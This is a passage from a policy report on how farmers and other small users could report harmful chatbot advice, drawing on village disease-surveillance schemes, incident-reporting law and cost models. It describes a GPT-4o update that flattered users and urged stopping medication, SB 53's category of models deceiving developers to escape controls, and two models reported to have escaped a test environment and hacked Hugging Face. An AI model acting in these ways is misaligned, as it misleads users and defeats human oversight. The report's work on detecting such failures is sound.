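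An intermediary might reduce the farmer's fear by keeping his name to herself. The developer could still send questions through her, which a completely anonymous report would not allow. Organizers could also tell users at the start that most reports will be false alarms and that they won't be blamed for one. These are guesses based on the reasons people gave for staying silent, and none of the trials tested them.

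### Vietnam and Ethiopia

Vietnam tried village reporting when it had no emergency on the scale of Ebola. *Event-Based Surveillance at Community and Healthcare Facilities, Vietnam, 2016–2017* (Clara, Do and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in four provinces with about 7% of the country's population. The pilot trained more than 7,000 people, mostly village health workers and their helpers, and put up about 15,000 posters showing what to report. Health stations also recruited people who were well placed to notice trouble, including moneylenders, landlords and factory managers.

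A reporter contacted the local health station, where staff decided whether the signal was real before telling the district. In one case, a village health worker heard that two guests had fallen ill after a wedding meal, which would have been easy to dismiss as a coincidence. She called the station within 30 minutes, and an investigation found 93 more people with food poisoning.

From September 2016 to May 2017, the stations reported 2,520 signals to the districts, which verified 176 of them, or 7%. The average time from detecting an event to notifying the district was under 24 hours for each common type of event. But only 24 of the 43 districts returned the form on timing, and there were no earlier figures or provinces without the system to compare these times with. Most participants said the system detected outbreaks earlier than before, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much earlier.

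A more recent paper, *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* (Baertlein, Dubad and colleagues, 2024), analysed two years of records from a system run by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, in the Doolo zone of Ethiopia. Many people there move around with their livestock and live far from a clinic, so the charity collected reports from local informants, partly through meetings in tea rooms. In the table comparing the three systems, "real" means a positive laboratory test for Sierra Leone and a report verified by officials for the other two.

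| System | Reports received | Left after a first check | Real cases or events | Share of reports that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 12,126 | about 11,300 | 16 | 0.13% |
| Vietnam | 2,520 | No separate count | 176 | 7% |
| Doolo zone | 1,010 | 265 | 168 | 17% |

Doolo's first check removed far more reports than Sierra Leone's. Health education supervisors who knew the communities discarded reports that clearly did not meet the agreed criteria. An epidemiologist then verified 168 of the remaining 265, or 63%. Of the verified reports, 58 needed a public health response, and Baertlein and colleagues base their positive predictive value of about 6% on these. They also give 14% for verified events, but this matches only the reports from community informants, who sent 916 of the total.

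Those informants were much better at recognising some problems than others. Officials verified 26 of their 54 reports of measles, but only 6 of 137 reports of malnutrition and 1 of 150 reports of deaths. Measles produces a visible rash. A death counted as an event only if it was part of an unusual increase, which is harder for an informant to judge than whether someone has died.

Other health organisations in the area sent only 62 reports, and 60% of these were real, probably because staff had already checked them. But 46 of the 58 alerts that needed a response came from the informants. A system that accepted only professional reports would have had many fewer false alarms, but it would have missed most of the problems that this one found. Nobody knows how many outbreaks the whole system missed, because there was no complete list to compare it with.

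Reports did not always bring quick help. The team verified 81% of signals within a day of the report, but the median time from an informant's report to a response was nine days, and the charity responded to only half of the alerts that needed a response. An evaluation in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, cited by Baertlein and colleagues, found quicker responses, but people in a camp are easier to reach than people across the Somali region.

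### Designing a scheme for AI failures

The village systems suggest starting with a short list of signals in everyday language. In Vietnam, participants asked the organisers to replace words such as "severe" and "dehydration". Baertlein and colleagues recommend dropping signals that never lead to action, such as the jaundice reports in Doolo. Neither team compared different lists. The measles results are some evidence that visible, specific signals work better, though measles may also have been more common.

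A list for farmers might include "The app told me to use a product that isn't for this crop", "The dose was different from the one on the packet" and "My plants got worse within a week of following the advice". It should also have a line for anything else. The first two would produce fewer false alarms, because farmers can check them against a label. The third would catch failures that no label covers, but it would also pick up much of the damage caused by weather and pests.

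Users would also need one contact whom they already know. In Sierra Leone each monitor had a supervisor to call, and in Vietnam there was a health station nearby, but no study compared having such a contact with using a national phone number or an app. In Doolo, informants who phoned in unusual events accounted for 129 verified events, while community health workers who counted cases of certain diseases each week accounted for two. The two groups worked in different places, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to prefer a phone call to a regular form.

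The contact could make a first check before passing a report on, which for an AI failure would be a reference check on the saved chat. Doolo's experience shows how much work a first check can save, but nobody measured how many real events were wrongly discarded. If 5% of the 745 discarded reports had been real, the system would have missed 37 events, or 18% of the total. An AI scheme should keep its rejected reports and have someone else re-examine a random sample.

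Training has the strongest evidence, because workshops had large effects on doctors and pharmacists in randomised trials. These trials did not include villagers. The support for repeating the training is mostly advice, based on how quickly the effects faded. Ratnayake and colleagues recommend regular refresher courses, but the Sierra Leone programme never formally tested what its monitors knew. A village volunteer who saw only one or two AI failures a year would need reminders even more than a doctor.

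The work would also have to fit around her other duties. Munyai, Mudau and Mashau (2025), in *Village health work in the primary healthcare of Zimbabwe*, interviewed 36 health workers in a district where village health workers already watch for disease, weigh babies, test for malaria and inspect kitchens. Interviewees complained of poor transport, inadequate training and irregular allowances. The study did not measure reporting, but these conditions could discourage a village health worker from walking to the next village to photograph a chat.

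People who report a problem also want to hear what happened. In group discussions in Doolo, participants said they were owed a response for supplying information. Some were disappointed when nothing happened after they reported sick camels, which the charity could not treat. Others wanted help for the patient they had reported as well as measures to protect everyone else. Baertlein and colleagues concluded that the system needed a clearer way of giving feedback, but they did not test one. The German doctors did get calls about their reports, but they also received training and payment, so the effect of the calls alone is unknown.

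A farmer who reports a bad herbicide plan will probably want help with his own field first, and an agent may be able to give it. She could tell him the same day whether the advice was wrong and whether she had sent his report on. To tell him whether anyone had corrected the chatbot, she would need an answer from the developer. The journalist who asked about Wu's sesame had not received one when the story was published.

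## Where reports about AI go and who acts on them

AI developers can respond to complaints quickly. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). Users complained in large numbers, and within days OpenAI went back to the previous version. Wu, by contrast, got only a promise from customer service to pass on his complaint.

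### Why OpenAI withdrew a flattering chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's version of events. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. Because of what they had seen by Sunday, staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

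Before the launch, a few expert testers had told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI thinks user feedback probably made the flattery worse. It had started training the model partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Rating buttons have a similar weakness for farm advice. Wu would probably have given his spraying plan a thumbs up on 10 July. If he had given it a thumbs down the next day, the developer would have learned that he was unhappy, but not that fomesafen kills sesame.

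Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter partly served as a reporting system, because likes and retweets showed that many people had the same problem and agreed it was serious. This is a conjecture, and OpenAI described feedback as only one of the signals it was watching. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these stories, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable response from OpenAI. They think one reason is that Reddit threads and magazine articles present individual stories, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions. The delusions were also harder to fix, because some had begun before the April update and restoring the old model would not have cured them.

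Flattery was well suited to social media because it affected nearly everybody and the screenshots were funny or alarming. A bad herbicide plan for sesame affects few people, and a screenshot of it looks like ordinary farm advice to anyone who doesn't know the chemical. Most small-scale users can't expect their problems to go viral, so they need a system that can detect a problem from a few dull complaints.

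### How single complaints become evidence

Dai and colleagues use the term "aggregated individual reporting" for a mechanism that collects reports about one AI system from the people it affects, who may include relatives and patients as well as users. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI system behaves, and acts if the reports show certain patterns. Dai and colleagues knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

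The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a government or charity. A developer can fix the fault and knows when it changed the model, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outsider can go to the press or to court, but usually knows only what the reports contain. A hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' appointments can't change the software, but it can tell its staff when not to rely on it and press the supplier to fix faults.

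VAERS, the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, shows how reports can become evidence. Its staff look for side effects that appear more often than usual after a particular vaccine. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that dividing the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

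The same approach could help sesame growers. Imagine that a chatbot's developer gets 20,000 complaints a month, of which two are normally about weedkillers for sesame. A new version of the model starts recommending fomesafen, and the two complaints become eight. The total has risen by only 0.03%, which nobody would notice. But if sesame complaints arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of getting eight or more in a normal month is

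1 − Σ e⁻² 2ᵏ / k! ≈ 0.0011, summing over k from 0 to 7,

or about one month in 900. The increase is obvious to anyone who counts sesame separately, which requires the reports to name the crop.

A developer that watched 1,000 such combinations of crop and product, each with two complaints a month, would still get about one false alarm a month. Dai and colleagues point to statistical tests that can check reports continuously while limiting the risk of false alarms. A person could also read the eight chats.

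If one saved chat and a photograph of the label are enough to prove that an AI made a mistake, an intermediary should send both at once, without waiting for statistics. She should keep doubtful cases, such as advice to use slightly less fertiliser, so that somebody can compare them with others.

Administrators also have to decide what would make them act. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about financial products to the companies concerned, which must respond. But Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led to enforcement or new laws, even though academics have found worrying trends in the same data. Similarly, a scheme that settled each farmer's complaint separately could keep farmers fairly satisfied while the chatbot kept making the same mistake.

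### The channels open to a small user

Researchers who test AI systems can also report faults to the developer in a structured form, a practice called flaw disclosure. Longpre and co-authors (2025) proposed a standard form, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer whose system might share the fault. Such a centre would help with farm advice, since several chatbots may have learned the same error from the same web page. But programmes that pay for reports usually fix problems one at a time, and Dai and colleagues note that organised testing often happens before release and involves selected people.

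The table shows the main channels at the end of 2026 and whether a case like Wu's would fit them, leaving aside the country he lives in.

| Channel | Who gets the information | Would a bad herbicide plan qualify? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating button or customer service | The developer | Yes | The developer decides |
| AI Incident Database | Editors of a public database | Yes; Wu's case is in it | A public record |
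| OECD monitor | Software that collects news stories | Yes, once the press has covered it | A public record |
| Flaw disclosure | The developer, and perhaps a shared centre | Only if the programme covers wrong advice | Usually a repair of that one fault |
| US financial complaints | The bureau, then the company | No | The company must respond |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | No | The developer must report and investigate |
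| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office | No | The office may review a report from the public |

Public databases preserve cases that companies might prefer to forget, and researchers can use them to see what kinds of harm occur. But Dai and colleagues point out that they mostly contain news events about many different AI systems. Counting those events shows what journalists covered, but little about how often one chatbot gives a certain bad answer. A farmer can submit a case to the AI Incident Database himself, while the OECD monitor depends on the press, but neither can make a developer change anything.

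Most of these channels also require users to write a complaint, often in English, and to know which organisation to send it to. National farm advice lines may be a better starting point in poorer areas. Anhui's 12316 line already takes calls from farmers about pesticides. India has a free telephone service for farmers, the Kisan Call Centre, and its government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended a national database of AI incidents. A phone line whose operators asked "Did an app recommend this?" and sent the answers to such a database would suit small users much better than a web form. This is a suggestion, not a description of how either service works.

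### What European and Californian law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the developer, or "provider", of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to national authorities. These incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The European Commission published draft guidance and a report form in September 2025, and said the rules would apply from August 2026.

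The EU has since postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the AI Act, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally apply already, but it probably has little effect while the main rules for high-risk systems are delayed.

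The list of fields includes hiring, education and access to essential services, but not farm advice. A herbicide plan from a general chatbot would therefore fall outside Article 73, no matter how much damage it did. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A ruined crop might conceivably count as serious harm to property, but the developer would have to learn of it before reporting it.

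If a small European firm uses an AI tool to rank job applicants and the tool discriminates illegally, that could be a serious incident involving a high-risk system. Once the postponed rules apply, the firm will have to tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident it identifies. Its owner may need help to recognise one, which Frazier's proposed extension staff could provide. People can also complain to a national authority under Article 85 if they think someone has broken the Act, but a wrong answer from an AI tool is not in itself a breach.

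The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, allows anyone to submit reports but covers very few events. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

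The definition of a critical safety incident includes:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of or tampering with a model's internal parameters that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

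The financial threshold is more than 40,000 times the roughly $21,000 that Wu lost. A catastrophic risk must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without supervision, or a model evading control. If 60 people were poisoned after following a chatbot's bad advice about mushrooms, the case would not qualify unless one of these conditions applied. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. That might rule out advice like that given to Wu, since the app company said its software combined public information from the internet.

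Members of the public can send confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027, it must also publish anonymous annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the legal database Counsel Stack's copy of the law. An extension agent who reported a dead sesame field would probably get no reply, and the summaries would not mention the report.

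In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not have to be reported under California's SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the hack itself and then asked for a stronger law. But the incidents it wants to add are those where a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

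California may soon expand its AI incident reporting law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement from 18 November, presents recommendations for doing so, but they are not yet law and mainly concern powerful models that might cause disasters. As Ziosi and co-authors (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, California also still has to decide how to sort the incident information it receives, and its choices may matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If the state accepted reports of everyday failures, it would need many more people to sort them.

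When developers release a new model covered by SB 53, they must publish a way for people to contact them. This minor provision is probably the law's most useful one for a small user. Developers don't have to reply, but an intermediary would at least know where to send a report.

### What the report should contain

An intermediary can make a complaint much more useful by collecting details before the farmer forgets them or deletes the chat. The table uses Wu's case as an example.

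| Item | What Wu's report might include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The app's name and version, and the date of the chat | The developer may have changed the model since |
| Question | His exact words, any photos, and his earlier question about rice | Earlier messages can affect the answer |
| Answer | The whole plan, including both herbicides and their doses | A summary might leave out the faulty part |
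| Local facts | 150 mu of sesame, sprayed by drone; seedlings dying the next day | Others can judge whether the spray was the cause |
| Reference check | The shop's and technician's statements, and a photo of the label | It separates a proven error from a suspicion |
| Consent | What he agrees to share, and with whom | The chat may contain private information |

California's portal requires much less detail. Under SB 53, a report must include the date of the event, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. That may be enough to alert an official to a disaster, but not enough for an engineer to reproduce a bad answer.

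Dai and colleagues mention that a report could also include details such as how serious the reporter thinks the problem is and what would have been better. In Wu's case, a better answer might have been "Do not use fomesafen on sesame; ask the township station about broadleaf weeds." A developer could turn this into a test for future versions of the model. The agent could also ask the question again in a new chat, as in a group audit, although a good answer the second time would not prove the report false.

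A farmer who has used a chatbot for a year may have told it about his debts, his health and his family. The developer needs only enough of the conversation to reproduce the error, so the agent could remove unrelated messages and mark where she cut them. She should get his separate consent to send the report to the developer, to send it to the authorities and to publish it, since a large sesame field in a named village could identify its owner even without his name.

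The form should also state whether the farmer wants compensation. A company might respond more defensively to a claim for money than to a report of a fault, and the farmer should know this before deciding what to ask for.

An agent who knows the farmer could also make fake complaints less likely. Dai and colleagues warn that open systems may attract coordinated attacks, like the floods of bad reviews some products get online. But if complaints came only through agents, they would reflect which farmers the agents visit, so users should still be able to report directly.

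### Whether complaints change anything

Two large experiments at rural health centres in Uganda tested whether ordinary people can improve a public service by monitoring it. They got different results.

In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) randomly assigned half of 50 communities and their clinics to a monitoring programme. Local organisations gave residents a report card on their clinic's performance. Residents and staff first met separately, then together, and agreed on a plan that the residents would monitor. A year later, clinics in the programme had about 20% more outpatients, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison communities.

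*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) reports a larger trial modelled closely on this one, covering 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households. Treatment quality and patients' satisfaction improved a little, but people did not use the health centres more and child deaths did not fall. The researchers found no evidence that monitoring by citizens had caused the small improvement in treatment.

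The larger trial deserves more weight because it had over seven times as many clinics. The first trial cut child deaths by a third, which is a surprisingly big effect for a few meetings and may have been partly luck. Child mortality in Uganda also fell a lot between the two trials, which left less room for improvement. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that complaints alone will greatly improve a service.

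Users of a chatbot have even less influence than these patients had. The Ugandan villagers could meet the nurses and agree on a plan with them, and would see them again the next week. A sesame grower will probably never meet anyone who works on the model. But a developer can sometimes block a dangerous answer for every user at once, while a nurse may lack the medicine or the time to do better.

Experience with other software suggests that collecting data from many users can help. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led it to change anything. FairFare, which collects data on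 drivers' pay from ride-hailing apps, was more clearly successful. According to Dai and colleagues, its data helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation.

Such projects can be short-lived, and many depend on grants. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser tool for checking drivers' pay that no longer exists. An extension service may last longer because it already has staff and a budget, although it would have to fit the extra work within them.

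An extension service also has more influence over some chatbots than others. If it offers farmers an app such as FarmerChat, then like the hospital, it can press the developer for changes or stop recommending the app. It has no such influence over a general chatbot that farmers download themselves, but it can still use the reports it collects to warn its own farmers. If three agents in Anhui had reported that an app was recommending fomesafen for sesame, the township stations could have sent a message to every grower the same day, without waiting for the company to reply.

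## What a programme might yield and cost, and how to test it

Agents can warn growers about an error only if somebody tells the agents about it. Nobody has measured how often that would happen, so the rates in the following example are assumptions, chosen to show how the steps interact.

### From 200 errors to 20 reports

A chatbot gives farmers 10,000 answers, and 200 of them contain a harmful error. Without help, farmers notice that something is wrong in 20% of those cases, rightly blame the chatbot in half of the cases they notice, and report 5% of those. The result is

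200 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 1 true report.

With a local intermediary, the three rates rise to 35%, 70% and 40%:

200 × 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.40 ≈ 20 true reports.

Farmers also wrongly suspect 1% of the 9,800 sound answers, or 98. If they report these at the same rates of 5% without an intermediary and 40% with one, about 5 and 39 false reports arrive, respectively. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

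| Assumptions | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Only noticing improves, to 35% | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |
| Only finding the cause improves, to 70% | 1.4 | 5 | 22% |
| Only reporting improves, to 40% | 8 | 39 | 17% |
| Intermediary improves all three | 20 | 39 | 33% |
| Same, but farmers suspect 3% of sound answers | 20 | 118 | 14% |
| Same as the fifth row, but only 50 harmful errors | 5 | 40 | 11% |
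| Same as the fifth row, and she discards 80% of false reports and 5% of true ones | 19 | 8 | 70% |

Improving reporting adds the most true reports, partly because the example assumes an eightfold improvement there and partly because reporting has the most room to improve. Perfect noticing would multiply the total by five, perfect diagnosis by two, and perfect reporting by 20.

However, better reporting doesn't raise the share of reports that are true, because it increases true and false reports in the same proportion. Better noticing and diagnosis do raise that share, but an intermediary could easily cancel the gain by making farmers more suspicious of everything. If farmers came to suspect more than about 2.5% of sound answers, a smaller share of reports would be true than without her. Checking reports before she forwards them improves accuracy the most.

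The noticing rates are guesses, although an experiment with planted errors produced similar figures. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. When it was right, both groups rated around 80% correctly. Farmers differ from radiologists in too many ways for the study to settle the rates, but it suggests that expertise helps people notice errors and that even experts miss many of them.

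The three steps are easier to compare with evidence when combined. In the example, 9.8% of harmful errors end in a report if there is an intermediary. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords, to 14,773 employees of a large company over 15 months. Employees who used computers often reported 22% of the fakes, those who used them rarely reported 10%, and those who used only specialised software reported 8%. So 9.8% is possible, but these employees had a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages and an IT department that read their reports.

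Some intermediaries may also do nothing. *Community-based surveillance in internally displaced people's camps and urban settings* describes a disease-reporting scheme in Yemen in 2020. In one governorate, only 14 of the 78 trained volunteers sent an alert, and among volunteers for displaced people, 18 of 31 did. Perhaps some of the others saw nothing to report. But if only 18% of intermediaries were active, as in that governorate, and farmers with inactive intermediaries behaved as if they had none, the expected number of true reports would fall from 20 to about 4.

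The benefit also depends on how many people encounter the same fault. If a fault reaches one farmer, the chance of a report is 0.5% without an intermediary and 10% with one. If it reaches 30 farmers who act independently, the chances are 14% and 95%. If it reaches 1,000, somebody will almost certainly report it either way. An intermediary therefore helps most with faults that affect a few dozen people, such as an error about one crop in one district.

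### What reporting networks have cost

Sierra Leone's network of village Ebola monitors cost $1.3 million to set up and about $129,000 a month to run. According to Ratnayake and colleagues, the monthly sum covered training, phones, motorbikes, fuel and incentives. Over seven months, the cost per alert was

($1,300,000 + 7 × $129,000) / 12,126 ≈ $182.

With 16 confirmed cases, the cost per case was about $138,000. These figures spread the whole start-up cost over only seven months. If the equipment and training had lasted five years, an alert would have cost about $87, including $74 in running costs. The cost per case was high mostly because Ebola had become so rare.

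A later Ebola alert system in the Democratic Republic of the Congo looks about a hundred times cheaper. Keita, Lucaccioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease*, put its cost at $1.80 per alert and $438 per case. It received nearly 195,000 alerts in under two years and found 804 cases. Its budget covered alert staff, ambulances and phones, but had no separate line for the teams that searched for cases and raised 63% of the alerts. Cost per alert is also a poor measure of value, because it falls when people send more alerts, even if the extra alerts aren't useful.

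Village doctors in one county in Jiangxi, China, entered their patients' symptoms into a computer every day so that health officials could look for outbreaks. *Measuring costs of data collection at village clinics by village doctors* (Ding, Fei and colleagues, 2015) estimated the cost of the doctors' time and computers at 1,423 yuan, or about $226, a year for every 1,000 villagers. The work took about 4% of a doctor's working day, and most doctors did it after hours. Each record cost about 22 cents. In 15 months, the records from 56 clinics produced eight warning signals, only one of which led to a laboratory-confirmed outbreak. At the median cost, data collection for the whole population covered would have come to roughly $31,000 over that period, not counting the county staff who followed up the signals.

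A Nigerian project is the closest to what an AI scheme would need. Chukwuocha, Bosede and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourced surveillance for neglected tropical diseases, Nigeria*, asked people in 45 communities to send photos of suspected skin and eye diseases by WhatsApp or Telegram. Each community chose a trusted resident with a smartphone, who got about 30 minutes of training. These residents sent 85% of the 512 photos, and experts confirmed disease in 75%. The reports were much more accurate than the village Ebola alerts, but many patients had had visible symptoms for years, so there was a backlog of easy cases to find.

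| Scheme | Cost per report | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, village Ebola monitors | $182 | $138,000 |
| Nigeria, photos of skin and eye disease | $74 | $98 |
| DR Congo, Ebola alerts | $1.80 | $438 |
| Jiangxi, village doctors' records | $0.22 | about $31,000 |

The budgets cover different things. The Nigerian figure, for example, includes only printed and educational materials and expert review. Costs also depend on the setting. In *Geographic Variation in Access to Dog-Bite Care in Pakistan*, a phone-based system for recording dog bites cost $7.15 per case, but its staff worked in emergency rooms, where victims came to them.

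Reporting AI failures could cost less than searching for Ebola cases. An agent can forward a saved chat without travelling to the next village, reports need no laboratory tests, and an extension service already pays its staff. But an agronomist may need longer to decide whether advice was wrong than it takes to recognise a swollen leg. Training would also need updating as chatbots change, and someone would have to keep in touch with several developers. If harmful errors are rare, the fixed cost per true report will be high.

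In a rough budget for the example, more than four fifths of the money would go to expert review of reports. If each farmer asks 25 questions a year, as the early Kenyan users of FarmerChat did, 10,000 answers represent 400 farmers. One intermediary for those farmers would cost about $209 a year, at Sierra Leone's running cost per monitor. Expert review of her 59 reports, at the Nigerian price of $17.60 each, would cost about $1,030. The total is roughly $1,240, or $67 for each additional true report, excluding start-up costs. If she discarded most of the false reports herself, as in the last row of the first table, the cost per additional true report would fall to about $38, not counting the time she spends checking.

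The Nigerian price covered a panel of five experts, so a single agronomist might be cheaper. Software could also do much of the sorting. In the phishing study, employees reported 7,191 real emails, but staff had to judge only 689 of them because a program dealt with the rest.

### Other ways to spend the money

An automatic check may find far more errors for the same $1,240. If it did as well as the language model that judged Pezego's drafts, it would flag about 168 of the 200 harmful errors (84%) and about 170 sound answers. Checking all 10,000 answers would cost $500, assuming five cents per answer.

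The check would also catch the errors before farmers saw them. Its main drawback is that only the company running the chatbot can install it. Like an officer's review, it misses errors that depend on facts about the farmer's field. Speed is a smaller problem. In *Pezego-HITL*, 95% of answers arrived within 15 seconds. Adding a round of automatic criticism and rewriting raised that to 29 seconds, but reusing approved answers brought it down to 13.

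Auditing a random sample of conversations finds few errors for the money. $1,240 pays for about 70 reviews at $17.60 each, which would find one or two errors. But a random audit can measure how common errors are, which reports cannot. If experts read 1,000 random answers and found 20 harmful errors, the true rate would probably be between 1.2% and 3.1%. From that rate, a programme could estimate how many errors its reporters were missing.

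Follow-up calls help at the reporting step, where the example has the most room for improvement. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) studied a cash programme for farmers in the Indian state of Telangana. A call centre asked farmers whether they had received their payments. The calls cost about $3.40 for each farmer reached in the monitored areas, and the answers matched other records 88.6% of the time. Where officials knew that the calls were coming, the number of farmers who missed out on their payment fell by 7.8%. Few people complain unprompted. India's food distribution system serves hundreds of millions of people, but it registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016.

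If callers got farmers to share 80% of the suspicions they already had about the chatbot, $1,240 would pay for calls to about 165 farmers and expert review of what they said, and would produce around 7 true reports. The estimate depends heavily on farmers remembering a year of advice, and the calls would not help them notice errors or find what caused them.

A programme could also combine farmers' results into ratings. Hasanain, Khan and Rezaee (2023), in *No bulls*, tried this with vets who artificially inseminate cows and buffaloes in Punjab, Pakistan. Insemination can fail even if the vet does everything right, so farmers have the same difficulty as with fertiliser. Before the trial, farmers' estimates of their own vet's success rate were almost unrelated to the actual rate.

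A call centre phoned farmers the day after a vet's visit to ask the price, and again after 60 days to ask whether the animal was pregnant. It then gave randomly chosen farmers the success rates and prices of the best government vets nearby. These farmers' later inseminations succeeded 17 percentage points more often, a 25% rise, and they paid no more. The estimate comes from 112 farmers and is significant only at the 10% level. Farmers mostly kept the same vets, who seem to have taken more care. Some vets had previously taken semen out of cold storage before setting off, which probably spoiled it. The scheme cost about $8 per farmer, and Hasanain and colleagues estimate a return of 275%.

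Chatbot ratings would need to be based on an equally clear result, such as whether the weeds died and the crop survived, and not just on whether farmers liked the answer. To tell an app with a 2% rate of harmful errors from one with 4%, a programme would need about 1,140 accurately judged answers from each. A company with millions of users also has little reason to worry about poor ratings in one district, unlike a village vet, who may fear losing a customer. But an extension service could still use the ratings to decide which app to recommend.

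| Use of up to $1,240 | Harmful errors found, out of 200 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local intermediary | 20 | She may be inactive or encourage false alarms |
| Automatic check of every answer | 168 | Needs the chatbot company's cooperation |
| Random audit | 1 or 2 | Finds few errors for the money |
| Follow-up calls | 7 | Misses errors that farmers have not noticed |
| Ratings | None directly | Compares services without identifying faults |

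These results depend on the assumptions, and changing a few of them could reorder the middle rows. But automatic checks have a large enough advantage that an app's developer should probably start with them. The checks would also make the intermediary's task harder. If they removed 84% of the harmful errors first, she would send only about 3 true reports along with the same 39 false ones, so 7% of her reports would be true. Those 3 might be errors that software cannot find, but somebody would have to pick them out from the false reports. The case for an intermediary is stronger with a general chatbot like the one Wu used, because local organisations can't add a check to it or read its logs.

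### A trial with planted errors

A trial could replace many of these assumptions with measurements. Researchers could plant a known number of errors in the advice and count how many are reported. Waiting for real errors would be slow, and nobody would know how many had gone unreported. The researchers would need to work with an advice service such as FarmerChat, whose staff control what users see.

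The trial would assign whole villages by lot to one of three arms, because farmers in the same village talk to each other and would share an intermediary:

- Farmers have the app, with a report button and a phone number for complaints.
- They also get calls asking whether anything in a recent answer seemed wrong. Callers ring the day after planted errors and the day after some ordinary answers, so that a call does not give an error away.
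- They have the button and number, plus a trained local intermediary who has a list of approved products and a contact at the developer.

Without the arm with calls, a good result for the intermediary might only show that farmers report more when anyone asks them.

Over a season, the app would give each farmer two deliberate errors and two answers that were surprising but true. For example, it might tell a farmer who will not plant for at least a month that a local maize variety takes ten months to ripen. The app would correct each error within 48 hours. The main outcome would be the share of farmers who sent a usable report of the first deliberate error, including the question, the answer and the date, before the app corrected it. Reports about the surprising but true answers would count as false alarms.

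Researchers can't use harmless errors to test whether farmers trace crop damage to a chatbot, so at the end of the season they could show farmers photos of damaged plants, each with a weather record and a saved chat. In half the cases the chatbot's advice would have caused the damage, and in the other half drought would have. Experts would also audit random real conversations in all three arms, warn farmers at once about any harmful error, and check whether anyone had already reported it. Each month, researchers could repeat the questions that had exposed real faults to see whether the developer had fixed them. They should also record costs and whether farmers still followed good advice.

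Deliberately misleading people who rely on an app needs strict safeguards:

- Farmers agree beforehand to receive occasional test errors, without knowing when, and can leave at any time.
- An ethics committee and a local agronomist approve every error. None concerns pesticides, doses, food safety, health or money.
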